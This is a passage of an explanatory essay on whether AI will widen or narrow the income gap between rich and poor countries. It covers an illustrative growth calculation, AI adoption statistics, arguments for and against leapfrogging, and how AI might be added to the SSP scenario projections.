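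An illustration, not a forecast, shows how a temporary delay can have a lasting effect. Rich countries have ten times the income of poor ones, and without AI both grow by 2% a year. AI adds 5 points to yearly growth, but poor countries receive it ten years late. After those ten years the gap is

$$10 \times \left(\frac{1.07}{1.02}\right)^{10} \approx 16.1$$

If both then grow by 7%, rich countries stay about sixteen times as rich as poor ones. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions about the period after year 10.

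| From year 10 | Gap in year 20 | Gap in year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor countries get the full 5 points | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Poor countries grow 2 points faster than rich ones | 13.4 | 9.3 |
| A permanent barrier limits poor countries to half the boost | 20.4 | 32.8 |
| Poor countries get the full boost, but it lasts only 20 years in each place | 16.1 | 10.0 |

With faster catch-up, the gap returns to tenfold after about 36 years. In the last row, it returns to tenfold after 30 years without any special effort by poor countries, because the boost ends ten years earlier in rich countries than in poor ones. A delay therefore widens the gap permanently only if AI keeps raising growth indefinitely. If AI raises output once and growth then returns to normal, latecomers eventually receive the same gain.

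Even with the permanent barrier, poor countries also end up at least twice as rich by year 40 as they would have been without AI. But a boost of five points a year is about ten times the American gain in the IMF's high case. With a boost of about half a point a year, as in that case, a ten-year delay would widen the gap only from 10 to about 10.5.

### How far behind are poorer countries?

AI use is spreading quickly almost everywhere, but the gap between the Global North and the Global South is growing. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts the shares at 27.5% and 15.4%. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points, while the ratio hardly changed, at just under 1.8.

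If the South keeps adding 1.3 points a quarter, it will reach the North's present level in a little over two years. In the illustration, a two-year delay would widen the gap only to 11. But people can use AI without earning money from it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* counts anyone aged 15 to 64 who has used a generative AI product, so a student who asks a chatbot one question counts as much as an accountant who uses it all day. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, with 70.1%. The United States ranks only 21st, with 31.3%, although it has the largest AI companies and the biggest gain in the IMF estimates.

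Averages for the whole South also hide how few people use AI in the poorest countries. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that about two in three people use AI in some rich countries, compared with close to 5% in many low-income ones. It also reports 1.2 billion users worldwide, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. That is below those countries' share of the world's population, which is more than four-fifths.

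Income explains part of the difference. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that the gap with the North widens sharply where GDP per person is below $20,000, and estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. Language also matters. AI use in Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, is lower than their income and internet access would predict.

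Computing capacity is far more concentrated than the use of AI. A few companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Chip manufacturing and large data centres are mainly in the United States, its partners and China, according to Cerutti and colleagues. A Nigerian company can use an American system over the internet, so a country's lack of computing capacity need not delay adoption. But it does affect who receives the payments and who can cut off access.

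### The case for leapfrogging

The World Bank argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Its best argument is that AI supplies expertise where experts are scarce. A village without a doctor or an agricultural adviser may gain more from a mediocre digital one than a city that already has plenty of both. The World Bank recommends "small AI", cheap tools that work through text messages or voice calls on basic phones. It reports that AI weather forecasts already help farmers decide what to plant.

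Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of running certain leading models has fallen by over 99%. Cerutti and colleagues point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built an advanced model with less computing power and released it for others to use and adapt. They compare this with M-Pesa, the Kenyan system that let people send and save money by phone before most had a bank account.

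The historical trend is also encouraging, but the figures behind it don't all measure the same thing. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months. Middle-income countries include Brazil and India, and heavy use there is little evidence of use in low-income countries such as Niger. Electricity also reached many countries long before most of their people had it.

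M-Pesa is also a limited precedent. It replaced a missing banking system with phones that people already owned. AI can similarly replace a missing expert, but it can't supply electricity or a hospital to treat the illness it has diagnosed. The World Bank accepts this and makes its promise conditional on power, connectivity, skills and better institutions. The forecast therefore depends on the kind of political development that was handled badly in the SSP projections.

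### The case against

Many countries grew rich by making goods more cheaply than rich countries could. Participants in the IMF exercise worried that robots would remove this advantage and that factories and services would move back to rich countries. Investment could follow them to places with reliable power and clear rules. In the fast scenario, demand for migrant workers also falls, which would close another route out of poverty.

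The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) puts the share of existing jobs at risk of automation by generative AI at 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income ones. The usual reassurance that poor countries have fewer jobs to lose leaves out jobs that will never be created, such as those in a textile factory or call centre that a company would otherwise have opened in Ethiopia in 2035. Those missing jobs may matter more for a country that hoped to develop as China did.

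The other concern is foreign ownership of AI services. If a Kenyan company replaces its office staff with an American AI service, its costs fall, but part of what it used to pay in local wages now goes abroad. Barhoumi and colleagues expect the loss of tax revenue to be worst for countries that consume AI services rather than produce them. Competition between suppliers would limit the flow of money abroad, as would free models that a local company can run itself. GATE does not represent separate countries, and the model that Cerutti and colleagues use does not include foreign owners, so neither can show which effect is larger.

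UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that without strong policies, AI could reverse the long narrowing of gaps between countries. The effects the IMF estimates are too small to do this on their own. A reversal would require something closer to the permanent barrier in the illustration, or the loss of export industries, which would slow the catching-up that already happens without AI.

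### AI is missing from the SSPs too

The SSPs predate the recent progress in AI, and none of the five narratives is about it. Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* that AI will soon affect all the key elements of the pathways and could quickly make them obsolete. They also suggest that AI tools could help researchers write better scenarios.

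Whether AI makes the existing income projections obsolete depends on how much it raises growth. An extra 5 percentage points of growth a year for just twenty years would raise average world income in 2100 under SSP2 from $60,000 to about $156,000, more than in SSP5. The IMF's high case, a one-time gain of nearly 4% in world output, would add only about $2,400, which is small compared with the existing range across the SSPs.

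The distribution of AI's gains is harder to add to the pathways than the total gain. SSP4's unequal world would suit a future in which a few companies own the AI, and SSP3's trade barriers suggest restricted access to chips. But the teams that project GDP would need to translate these conditions into different growth rates for countries such as Senegal and Singapore, and most of their projections assume that a country's disadvantages fade over time.

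### What a shared set would probably assume

The first common set of AI scenarios is more likely to ignore how gains are distributed than to assume that everyone shares them. A model like GATE already produces the figures that users would ask for first, such as world output, investment and the share of tasks automated. Economists who distinguish between countries mostly expect the gaps between rich and poor countries to widen, at least for a while, so ten-year scenarios that used their work would probably not project rapid catch-up by poorer countries.

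A set of scenarios that ran to 2050 or later would need a baseline for growth without AI, and the SSP projections are the obvious source. Using them would bring back the assumption that poorer countries converge with richer ones, however cautious the assumptions about AI. Modellers would also have to project each country's preparedness for AI, which the IMF could hold fixed for ten years but nobody could plausibly hold fixed for fifty. The simplest way would be to derive it from income, as researchers did with governance in the SSPs. Myanmar's score would then rise with its projected income, even if the war continued.
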